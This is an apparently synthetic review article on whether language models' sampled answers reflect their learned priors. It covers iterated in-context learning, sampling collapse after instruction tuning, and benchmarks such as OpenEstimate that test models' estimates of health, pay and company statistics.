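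Film takings have a lower limit in reality, and a power law needs one to be a proper distribution. With this limit, the median chain stops falling but loses nearly all of its long tail. About 20% of films in the prior earn more than ten times the minimum, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 answers once the chain has settled. The chain would therefore make a prior that includes blockbusters look as though it had almost none.

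### Can a different starting value expose the problem?

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that the problem is real, using another of Zhu and Griffiths' experiments. GPT-4 saw the results of 10 coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program then flipped a simulated coin 10 times, with the chance of heads set to match GPT-4's prediction, and asked again. The answers clustered near 0 and 100, as if GPT-4 thought that most coins nearly always land on one particular side.

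Cui and Yu point out that a model with no such belief would give the same result if it merely copied the proportion it had seen. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100, and the next 10 flips come from a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The number of heads varies randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10. The model then always predicts 0 or 100, respectively, and the chain stays there. The share of chains that end at all heads equals the average proportion of heads at the start, so it depends on the starting values the researcher chose.

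Cui and Yu therefore propose running chains from several starting values. If the final distribution depends on the starting value, the model is not drawing from a posterior. They tried this on six models from 2024. On coins, GPT-4o-mini failed the test exactly as expected if it were copying. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave bell-shaped distributions around 50% whatever the starting value. On lifespans, all six models settled on similar distributions from every starting value, and Cui and Yu concluded that the models were drawing random samples.

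That conclusion is too strong. The starting value makes no lasting difference to the median chain for pharaohs either, because its effect on the mean halves every round, as it does with true draws. Cui and Yu concede that some deterministic processes could pass their test, but reply that a common endpoint usually shows the model has a specific prior. The median chain does come from a specific prior, but its output is much narrower than that prior. Their own coin results include a similar case, in which GPT-4o ended near 100% heads from every starting value. They attribute this to its tendency to avoid predicting zero heads rather than to a prior favoring two-headed coins.

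A chain of model answers that settles on one distribution is generally weak evidence that the model has a coherent prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) considers chains in which a model repeatedly fills in one missing value given the others. If every possible value always has some chance of coming up, the chain settles on a single distribution even when no prior could explain all the model's answers. The paper describes that distribution as a compromise between the model's conditional answers.

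A more direct check is to ask the same question many times. Under the Gaussian prior, replies about a 51-year-old man should have a standard deviation of about 14 years. If nearly every reply is 78, the chain cannot be sampling from the model's prior, even if it converges.

### Do models update as the method requires?

Even if its answers are perfectly random, the model must also give the evidence the weight that the researcher assumes. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, they measured how a remark about enjoying "social observers" changed a model's odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They compared this with the change Bayes' theorem requires, given the model's own probabilities for the remark. Larger models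 followed the theorem more closely, but every model updated too little. In the smallest and largest models of each family, the log odds typically moved between 30% and 48% as far as they should have.

Such caution would distort a chain. Given how long a pharaoh has reigned so far, a model should multiply the prior probability of each longer total x by 1/x. Suppose a model with the correct prior multiplies by only the square root of that factor, but otherwise draws its answers perfectly. The chain then settles on the prior multiplied by √x, with a mean of 23.4 years and a standard deviation of 14.8 years, which overstates the model's mean expected reign by nearly five years. This example only illustrates the size of the effect, because nobody has measured whether models underweight evidence about reigns as they do remarks about novelists.

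Small models can also be inconsistent from one answer to the next. A Bayesian reasoner's average future belief must equal its present belief, since otherwise it could predict which way it will change its mind. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. They note that steadiness on average is necessary for Bayesian consistency but does not prove it.

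Newer models are better at updating probabilities on new evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a statement and then one sentence that made it more or less likely. In all 15 set-ups, which included versions of GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the stated probability moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The data don't show how far it should have moved, so the models could still be moving too little or too much. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of proteins and set all the probabilities themselves, so they knew the correct answers. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed exact posteriors and, with access to code, closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

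This doesn't necessarily make the chain method safer. A model that can work out the whole posterior may well give the mean or median when told to reply with a single value, and its chain would then be much too narrow. It makes more sense to ask such a model for the distribution itself.

### Newer models and real lifespans

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares models' expectations with real data, which the GPT-4 study did not do, but only for lifespans and without a chain. The researchers told 11 models from 2025 or earlier an American's sex and current age. Each model guessed the age at death and gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then looked up the real probability in US government life tables.

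The models' guesses were close to the best possible. The ideal guess for each question would fall within the stated range 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 48.4%. The models therefore estimate the centre of the distribution well for people of different ages, although guessing well requires much less knowledge than estimating the whole distribution.

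Their stated probabilities were less accurate. Averaged over all the models, they were 34.2% confident of being within 1 year, when 9.6% of guesses were, and 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, when 92.0% were. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the guess, the real figures imply a standard deviation of about 12 years at either range, while the models' confidence implies about 3 years at the narrow range and 16 at the wide one. No single bell curve fits both confidence levels, so the models got the shape of the distribution wrong as well as its width, with too sharp a peak and too much weight far from it. This calculation is rough because it pools models and people of different ages.

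The models also differed widely in calibration, which the average does not show. The five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time. The other six were 66.5% confident and right 52.8% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's followed it closely.

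Part of this success may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for signs that it drew on specific figures from the life tables. It found strong signs in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, 50% of o3's, and none of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's guesses were still as good as any, so good guesses about lifespans evidently don't depend on reciting the tables. Good probabilities might, since the three models that drew on the tables most often were all among the four best calibrated. Whether a model remembers the table or has absorbed the pattern in some other way makes no difference to someone asking about a lifespan, but it matters more for poems and cakes, which have no official tables to remember. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Cui and Yu asked newer models about those.

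## Why a model's samples differ from the distribution it describes

Iterated in-context learning recovers a model's prior only if the model answers with random draws. Chatbots are poor at drawing randomly, even when the request specifies the whole distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, at a temperature of 1. It replied 42 in 78% of cases, and 85 of the 100 numbers never came up. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

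Asking for specific probabilities worked no better. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The percentages therefore only determined which option the model repeated. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same pattern in every model tested: as the requested probability of an answer rises, its actual frequency jumps in a single step instead of rising steadily.

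### Measuring the collapse

Jang and colleagues measure the error by the total variation distance between the requested distribution P and the distribution of answers Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × (sum over all options x of |P(x) − Q(x)|)

Total variation distance is the share of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no options in common. If a model is asked for a 70/30 split and produces 100/0, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

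Total variation distance ignores how far apart the options are, so mistaking a lifespan of 77 for 76 counts as much as mistaking it for 30. It therefore suits survey answers better than quantities. For quantities, the squared Wasserstein distance is more informative, and it splits into terms for location, spread and shape. Suppose a model always gives 78 as a man's lifespan, while real lifespans have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 16. The location term is 9, the spread term is 256 and the shape term is 0. The shape term is zero only because a single repeated value has no spread, so these samples can't show whether the model has learned the right shape.

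### Why a higher temperature doesn't repair it

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more common, but GPT-4o's probabilities are far too lopsided for this to fix the mismatch. In the 70/30 task, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one in favor of A. The gap was only 6.5 without any instruction about percentages, so asking for B 30% of the time made B less likely.

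Sampling divides this gap by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, the gap falls to about 7.4 and the odds are still 1,600 to one. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and therefore a temperature of about 17. At that temperature, a token whose log probability is 30 below that of the most likely token, which the model would normally never produce, becomes 18% as likely as the most likely token. With thousands of such tokens in the vocabulary, most of the output would be nonsense.

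No single temperature would work for every request. Jang and colleagues calculate that matching one of their five-option target distributions would require a temperature of at least 56. No finite temperature can produce an exact 50/50 split if the two options' logits differ, because dividing a nonzero difference by a finite number never makes it zero.

### How training contributes

The collapse grows during post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model from every stage, and Jang and colleagues tested each copy on the same five targets.

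| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred replies | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Further training of other kinds needn't have this effect. Another open model, Qwen2.5, had a distance of 0.203 as a base model, 0.168 after extensive training on material other than instructions, and 0.540 after instruction tuning. These comparisons have a weakness, because the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with identical prompts, in which they added different fractions of the change that tuning makes to a model's weights. The more of the change they added, the further the answers generally were from the target.

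Base models aren't reliable samplers either. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the base model failed on both five-option targets. Tuning helped in one case, reducing Llama-3.1-8B's distance on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02, although the model's average distance over all five targets increased.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame a "typicality bias" in the people who rate a model's replies during training. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, they examined 6,874 pairs of replies and found that raters consistently preferred the more familiar ones. This bias can't be the whole cause, because OLMo-2's sampling got worse at the first stage, before any training on preferences. Mistral-7B also shows a large gap (0.20 before tuning, 0.45 after), although its developers describe tuning it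 without human ratings. Jang and colleagues suggest a more general reason: if training rewards each answer separately, a model does best by always repeating the one with the highest expected reward.

Something similar happens in ordinary prose. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared how unpredictable models' own text is with how well the models predict human text. Instruction tuning made the largest models' text too predictable, while base models' text was too unpredictable and became more erratic as it went on.

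Newer chatbots differ widely from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 to all 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. GPT-5.4's average distance on the five targets was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

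Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the five targets. Eight asked for one random answer at a time, some with extra help such as examples or feedback on the model's past bias, and their average distances ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution, either by writing out 20 typical draws or by stating the probabilities, and both had an average distance of 0.03. Ordinary software then made 200 random draws from the stated probabilities. Because those draws were random, even a perfect description would have had an average distance of about 0.04, so GPT-4o's stated probabilities may have contained no error.

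In one of the eight failed prompts, the sampling went wrong when GPT-4o picked the random numbers. The prompt used a standard sampling method, in which GPT-4o had to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching answer. For the 70/30 target, the answer was A for numbers up to 0.7 and B for numbers above it. GPT-4o looked up the right answer every time for this target, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

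The lists of 20 values are not random samples either. GPT-4o wrote the values in almost the same order each time, and its lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. It was composing each list to have the right proportions, so the list is closer to a description of the distribution than to a set of samples from it.

Language models have more trouble composing a list of samples when the target distribution is a smooth curve. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), the best model's lists passed a statistical test for 40% of the distributions, and the median model's for 7%. When the models gave one value per request, 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that lists sometimes fitted a flat distribution but fitted a Gaussian badly. The first values in the Gaussian lists always fell in the same narrow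 range, so pooling only those values would badly underestimate the spread.

Choi and colleagues tested a compromise between requesting values separately and requesting them in a list. They had Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly replace one value in a set after seeing the others. The resulting values were closer to the target distribution than those from separate requests, and less correlated with one another than those in a list.

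### A test of knowledge about the world

The score of 0.03 does not measure what GPT-4o learned in training, because the prompt gave it the distribution and it only had to repeat or lay out the percentages. Jang and colleagues' test on opinion surveys is much more relevant, because the model had to supply the distribution itself.

One study tested GPT-4o on 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distribution of these sampled answers was an average distance of 0.46 from the real one. When GPT-4o was instead asked once for the share of the population choosing each answer, the average distance was 0.22. The stated distribution was also closer than the sampled one for three small open models.

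The descriptions were still far from perfect, since correcting them would require moving 22% of the respondents to a different answer. But sampling added a large error of its own. In a separate check that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. Real people who share six characteristics often disagree, and the sample lacks this variation.

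Unrepresentative invented people don't explain the gap either, because the distance was still 0.48 when they had the characteristics of actual respondents. Sampling also isn't the safer choice on subjects the model knows little about. On the 25 questions GPT-4o described worst, the distance was 0.49 for sampling and 0.34 for describing.

Researchers who need a separate answer for each simulated person can recover some of the variation by randomizing the order of the options and the wording of the question. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, whereas changing spacing and punctuation made almost no difference. Randomizing order and wording also brought the gaps between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the added variation was not just noise.

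Zhang and colleagues propose a related method, verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several possible answers in one reply and gives a probability for each. Despite its name, the method produces a stated distribution. Its distance on the 100 survey questions was 0.23, statistically indistinguishable from 0.22. Its advantage for open questions, such as a request for a joke, is that nobody needs to list the options beforehand.

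A model's answers about opinions on a five-point scale are only indirect evidence of how well it estimates lifespans or prices. A model could estimate roughly how many Americans agree with a statement and still be poor at estimating how often a repair bill exceeds $5,000.

### A pull towards ideal values

Collapse mainly narrows a sampled distribution, but samples can also be off-centre. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues found that a model's samples tend to shift from the value it gives as average towards the value it gives as ideal (*A Theory of LLM Sampling*, 2024; published in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*).

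They asked GPT-4 three separate questions about each of 500 quantities, such as daily hours of television. One asked for the average (A), one for the ideal (I), and one simply for "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day", which they treated as the sample (S). Their measure of the pull is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α means that the sample has moved from the average in the direction of the ideal. Dividing α by the distance between A and I puts all quantities on the same scale. If a model gave an average of 4 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 3.5, α would be 0.5 and the scaled value 0.25, a quarter of the way to the ideal.

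GPT-4 gave usable answers for 444 quantities where its average and ideal values differed. Its sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of them, or 68%. The figure for Llama-3-70B was 73% before tuning and 78% after, so tuning seems to strengthen the pull toward the ideal but not to create it. These percentages measure only the direction of the pull, not its size. When GPT-4 acted as a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, its estimate was on the ideal side of its own average in 26 cases. The ideal was usually a faster recovery, so a hospital that planned its beds around such estimates could run short.

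Skewed distributions could explain some of these results without any bias in the model. If a few patients take very long to recover, the average recovery time is higher than the typical one. For a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, the median is only 61% of the mean. A model that correctly gave the median as its sample would therefore appear biased towards faster recovery.

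An experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues showed GPT-4 how many hours each of 100 people spent on it, with a grade beside each number. The hours were drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4 correctly reported the average as about 45. But when they asked it to pick a sample number of hours, its picks averaged 45.0 if numbers near 45 had the best grades, 36.5 if low numbers did, and 46.7 if high numbers did. The grades therefore shifted its picks down by 8.5 hours in one case and up by only 1.7 in the other.

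This is a location error in the samples. Sivaprasad and colleagues compare only the centres of the distributions, so their measure can't detect a shape error. If the pull moved every value a quarter of the way to the ideal, the distribution would shift and become a quarter narrower but keep its shape. The shape would change only if the pull acted unevenly, for example by moving extreme values proportionally more than ordinary ones.

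The average A is the model's own figure, so for real quantities it may itself be wrong. *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* (2026), one person's informal re-run on GPT-4o-mini, compares answers about 24 quantities with outside data. The sample was closer to the real figure than the model's stated average in 10 cases, further away in 8 and no different in 6. The re-run also found a pull towards the ideal for only 11 of 25 quantities. It is too small to overturn the original result, but it suggests that the pull varies between models and doesn't always make an answer worse.

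### Training models to sample

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that training can correct much of the sampling failure. They trained 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. They used 24 families of distributions for training and held out 12 others for testing, including the Poisson and Weibull distributions and mixtures of up to four bell curves.

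Two training methods gave similar results. The first trains the model on the correct probability of every next token. If 30% of the target distribution's probability lies on numbers that begin with 7, the model learns to give "7" a probability of 30% as the first token, and then learns the right probabilities for the tokens that follow. The second method trains the model on many random draws from the target and needs about ten times as many training steps.

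Baldelli and colleagues measured the average gap between the quantiles of the model's samples and those of the target distribution, relative to the target's width. Training typically cut this error by a factor of two to four, both on the held-out families and on new parameters for the familiar families. Changing the original models' temperature could not match the trained models' combination of valid numbers and a good fit.

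The training also affected everyday requests, such as naming a random city or animal. Among 100 answers to the same request, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49% with the first method and 36% with the second. Variety increased clearly in eight of the 12 models but fell in three small ones. Greater variety doesn't prove better calibration, because the requests didn't specify how often each answer should come up. Most models also improved when the request implied a target, which was to write quiz questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the first method made seven of them produce fewer valid questions.

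The training mainly hurt arithmetic. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell substantially, perhaps because the training used only short answers without reasoning. On a combined score for five general tests, most models did best before the training. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.46 to 0.33 or 0.39, depending on the training method, while Qwen3-14B improved from 0.68 to 0.72 with either method.

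This training does not teach a model what the world is like, because the prompts supplied the parameters. A model trained this way might sample faithfully from a mistaken belief about how long pharaohs reigned. The training also cut off the far tails of the distributions and moved their probability to the last remaining value. Baldelli and colleagues warn that this can distort heavy-tailed targets, which would include box-office takings.

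### Which method measures what

Asking a model the same question many times measures what answers users will receive. It is the right way to find out whether a thousand sellers of similar cars would all be given the same price. But it is an unreliable test of knowledge, because a narrow spread of answers may come from tuning rather than from a narrow prior. The narrow distributions that GPT-4 produced in its chains of questions may also come from tuning.

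The better way to find out what a model has learned about a population is to ask for probabilities or quantiles and say that the question is about individual cases, not the average. The answer can show a long tail that repeated single answers would miss. It may still be wrong, and stated intervals are often too narrow. A list of typical values serves a similar purpose, but researchers shouldn't treat its entries as independent draws. A base model's token probabilities avoid the effects of tuning, though they partly reflect how often numbers appear in writing.

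A model can state a good distribution without using it when it picks a number. GPT-4 put the average time spent glubbing at 45 hours but still picked numbers around 36 when low values had the best grades. Anyone who plans to rely on a model's single-number estimates therefore has to test those estimates directly, in the wording they will use.

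## What models know about health, pay and company statistics

A language model that gives a good estimate of a health or salary statistic may only be repeating a published figure. To avoid this, Renda and colleagues built OpenEstimate, a benchmark of questions about groups so specific that probably nobody has published the answers. One question is about the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. A model that has learned how weight varies with diabetes and depression could still make an estimate.

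### Questions without published answers

The questions come from three datasets: NHANES, a US government health survey that includes physical examinations; job listings from the recruitment site Glassdoor; and PitchBook, a database of company financing. A program picks up to three conditions at random and averages some quantity over the people, jobs or companies that meet them. It skips groups that are too small. It also skips groups whose average is within 5% of the overall average, so a model can't do well by always giving the overall average. Of the resulting 178 statistics, 74 are about health, 61 about company finance and 43 about pay. Only 19 cover a whole dataset, and models may have seen some of those in training.

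The prompt asks the model to reason about the statistic, choose a type of distribution and state its parameters. It also tells the model to describe its uncertainty about the group's average, not the variation between individuals. Renda and colleagues tested six models from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini.

### How many data points is a guess worth?

Errors in kilograms and errors in dollars can't be averaged together, so the benchmark compares each model with someone who knows nothing about the subject but can look up five random members of the group:

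error ratio = (average error of the model's estimates) / (average error of estimates from five data points)

A ratio below 1 means that the model did better than five data points. More generally, if individuals have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n of them has a standard error of σ/√n. A model whose estimates typically miss by e is therefore worth

n = σ²/e²

data points. If the weights of adults in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, a model that typically misses the average by 9 kg is worth about five people. To be worth 100 people, it would have to come within 2 kg. Because of the square, a model with an error ratio of 2 is worth only slightly more than one data point.

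Renda and colleagues say the models' priors are worth about five data points. Most models had average errors no better than estimates from five data points, and some did significantly worse. The table shows the same comparison for the CRPS, which scores the whole stated distribution.

| Model | Health | Pay | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
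| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 2.50 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 3.31 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.76 | 4.56 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.17 | 10.56 | 2.74 |

Llama-3-8B did so badly partly because it misread the units.

These ratios don't show that the models' estimates are more accurate for company finance than for pay, because five data points give a much more accurate average for pay. Suppose that pay in a group of jobs has a standard deviation of 25% of the average, while company funding is log-normal with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. The standard error is then 11% for the average of five jobs and 59% for the average of five companies. A model estimate that missed by 30% would be much less accurate than the five-job average but more accurate than the five-company average.

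Renda and colleagues also report how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than real data was, and how often adding the model's prior to the data helped.

| Subject | Model beats 5 data points | Model beats 30 data points | Model plus 5 points beats 5 points alone | Model plus 30 points beats 30 points alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |
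| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |

On health, o4-mini's estimates were usually closer to the true value than estimates based on data from five people, but their CRPS was slightly worse, which suggests that a minority of them were badly wrong. On company finance, o4-mini beat estimates based on data from five companies about half the time, and the same was true with thirty companies. This could happen if about half of o4-mini's estimates were very good and the other half were far off.

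Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, give a similar figure for a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, although for a very different quantity. They asked it what fraction of a test's questions a named AI system would answer correctly, and compared its estimates with what one could learn by grading some of the system's answers. If k of n graded answers are correct, a simple estimate of the system's accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 50% when n is 0. For a true accuracy a, the expected squared error of this estimate is

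(n·a(1 − a) + (1 − 2a)²) / (n + 2)²

On one set of 277 cases, Claude's guess was about as accurate as an estimate from four graded answers, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10 answers. Claude's typical error was 0.17, and the formula gives 0.178 for three answers and 0.167 for four. These figures use averages of 0.16 for (1 − 2a)² and 0.21 for a(1 − a), which follow from the typical error of 0.20 for a constant guess of 50%. On another set of 400 cases, Claude's guess was about as accurate as an estimate from eight answers.

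Most of this knowledge came from the names of the systems. Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs of systems correctly when given only their names, and 82.0% when given full descriptions. On tests released after its training data ended, its advantage over simply ranking newer systems higher shrank to 2 percentage points.

### Why a weak guess can still improve on data

o4-mini's estimates of pay were usually less accurate than estimates from five data points, but adding them to the data improved the result 71% of the time. This happens because the model's errors are unrelated to the sampling errors in the data, so the two partly cancel. Bayes' theorem weights each source by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the data have a standard error of 10 and the model typically misses by 20. If the model's prior has a matching standard deviation of 20, its estimate gets a weight of 20%, and the combined error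 falls from 10 to 8.9.

If the same model were overconfident and stated a standard deviation of 5, its estimate would get a weight of 80%, and the combined error would rise to 16.1. Someone with a little data would then do better to ignore the model. The improvements for o4-mini therefore suggest that its stated uncertainty was usually not that far off.

A prior matters less as data accumulate. On health, o4-mini's prior helped in 70% of cases when there were data from five people, but in only about half when there were data from thirty. Shan and colleagues simulated their task and found that after about seven graded answers, it made almost no difference whether their method had started from 50%, Claude's estimate or the true accuracy. On company finance, the share of cases that improved rose with more data, but that share counts small and large improvements equally.

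### Estimates that are too high, and confidence that means little

Renda and colleagues tested for bias by splitting each stated distribution into four parts of equal probability. A calibrated model would have a quarter of the true values in each part. In all three fields, more than a quarter fell into the lowest part, so the models tended to overestimate. For company finance, the highest part also contained too many true values, so the stated distributions were too narrow as well. Even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of the estimate to cover 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated Gaussian needs only 1.3. On pay, the models were underconfident, so they did worse than a sample of five job listings because their estimates were off-centre rather than because of overconfidence.

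A model's stated uncertainty is still useful if it is larger for worse estimates, because users can then tell which ones to distrust. Stated uncertainty generally followed this pattern for health, but not reliably for pay or company finance.

Changing the prompt or the model settings had little effect on GPT-4o or o4-mini. Renda and colleagues tried different opening instructions and different levels of temperature or reasoning effort. They also asked for the distribution as parameters, as five quantiles, and as a mean and standard deviation.

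Training may help more. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a strong model invent over 10,000 situations, such as a series of matches between players of unknown skill, and write a program for each. The programs calculated the correct distributions for quantities like a player's strength, and the researchers trained small open models to reproduce them. The training reduced Llama-3-8B's average error on OpenEstimate from 29.0 to 23.3. It cannot have taught the model the average salary of any group of workers, so the model probably became better at using what it already knew. On a score that also depends on the stated uncertainty, training on whole distributions helped more than training on only their means.

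### A test of centre and width, not of shape

The models stated only Gaussian, log-normal and beta distributions (beta is a flexible family for proportions). The prompt offered no others, though Renda and colleagues suggest that the models chose these because they are common in the three fields.

Shape errors are also unlikely to show up in these questions, because each answer is one fixed number. A model could represent company funding as a bell curve, with no giant start-ups, and still score well if it had the right average and a sensible margin of error. OpenEstimate therefore measures errors of location and spread in a model's uncertainty about a statistic, but it gives almost no evidence of how accurately the model represents variation among individual companies, salaries or patients.

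### Newer models, similar questions

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave 400 questions of this kind to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions drew on NHANES, Glassdoor, a personality survey and a collection of health statistics by country. Among the best models, Gemini 3 Pro had a median error of 16% to 21% of the true value, depending on its reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had a median error of about 90%. An error that large suggests more than ignorance, and part of it could come from confusing units, as Llama-3-8B did.

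More reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort, but across all the reasoning models there was no significant trend in accuracy or calibration.

The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, so newer models are still overconfident. The wording of the questions may have exaggerated this, because at least one asked for a percentage and its "95% confidence interval", which could mean the survey's margin of error instead of the model's own uncertainty. For a survey of 500 people, that margin is about 4 percentage points, far narrower than a range that reflected the model's uncertainty would be.

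The errors on health went in the opposite direction from those in OpenEstimate. On questions about how common something is among Americans, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Both results can be right, because these questions asked for percentages, while OpenEstimate's health questions include averages such as weight and cholesterol. No single correction, such as lowering every estimate by 10%, would fix both sets of errors.

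Hobor and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on low percentages when unsure. They add that the models beat a constant guess of 50% on 97.5% of questions where the truth was below 20%, but on only 57.8% where it was above 50%. This comparison is weak evidence because a guess of 50% is easier to beat when the truth is further from 50%. If the truth is 10%, any answer from 0% to just under 50% beats that guess, but if the truth is 55%, only answers between 50% and 60% do.

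In a small trial, web search made the answers worse overall. It raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%, while GPT-5.2 may have improved. One possible reason is that a search finds a published figure for a somewhat different group. An agent that can run code can do better by downloading the NHANES data and calculating the answer.

### Ten surveys and two ways of asking

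*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know how characteristics vary across the US population. In the paper's example, a 45-year-old woman who feels constantly tired asks a chatbot how likely she is to have diabetes, given her age, weight and smoking history. A good answer has to start from how common diabetes is among women like her.

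The benchmark uses ten US datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, income, education and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model has to give the distribution of one characteristic by another, such as employment by age. Another 94 tasks break down a yes-or-no characteristic by two to five others, such as diabetes by age, sex, race and income.

Plečko and colleagues asked about each group in two ways. One was to ask about a person, as in "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with the options A for yes and B for no. They read the model's probabilities for the two letters and rescaled them to add up to one. If A had a probability of 0.01 and B had 0.03, the model's answer counted as 25%. They repeated this with the letters swapped, in case the model preferred one letter, and averaged the two results.

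The other question asked for the probability that a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana. The model chose from 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty ranges of five percentage points each. Plečko and colleagues took the midpoint of the range to which the model gave the highest probability.

They then measured how far the model's percentages were from the survey's, giving larger groups more weight, and turned the distance into a score:

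score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / baseline's distance)

with a minimum of 0. A model that nobody could statistically distinguish from the survey scores 100. The baseline is an equal split between the options or, on the yes-or-no tasks, a constant answer of 0% or 100% if that is closer to the truth.

| | Best open model, question about a person | Best open model, question about a probability |
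|---|---|---|
| One condition | 22 | 41 |
| Two to five conditions | 17 | 33 |

Models did best on arrests, census data, university degrees and occupations. For three of these topics, government websites publish the tables that the questions used. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the questions and found none.

They found no clear trend in scores between two and five conditions, though they had expected scores to fall because each added condition multiplies the number of groups a model must know about. Scores were lower with several conditions than with one, but the tasks with several conditions covered fewer subjects and used the stricter baseline, so the extra conditions may not be the cause.

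GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on 63 of the tasks with several conditions, where the questions were only about probabilities. For comparison, Plečko and colleagues scored the strategy of giving every group the true national rate, which earned 46 points. They note that every model's score would fall to nearly zero if this strategy were the baseline.

### Do the low scores show that models lack the knowledge?

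Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models do not hold robust knowledge of these distributions. The question about a person is poor evidence for this, because a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are how often it would give each answer in the long run at a temperature of 1. The same collapse that makes chatbots repeat one answer therefore distorts these probabilities.

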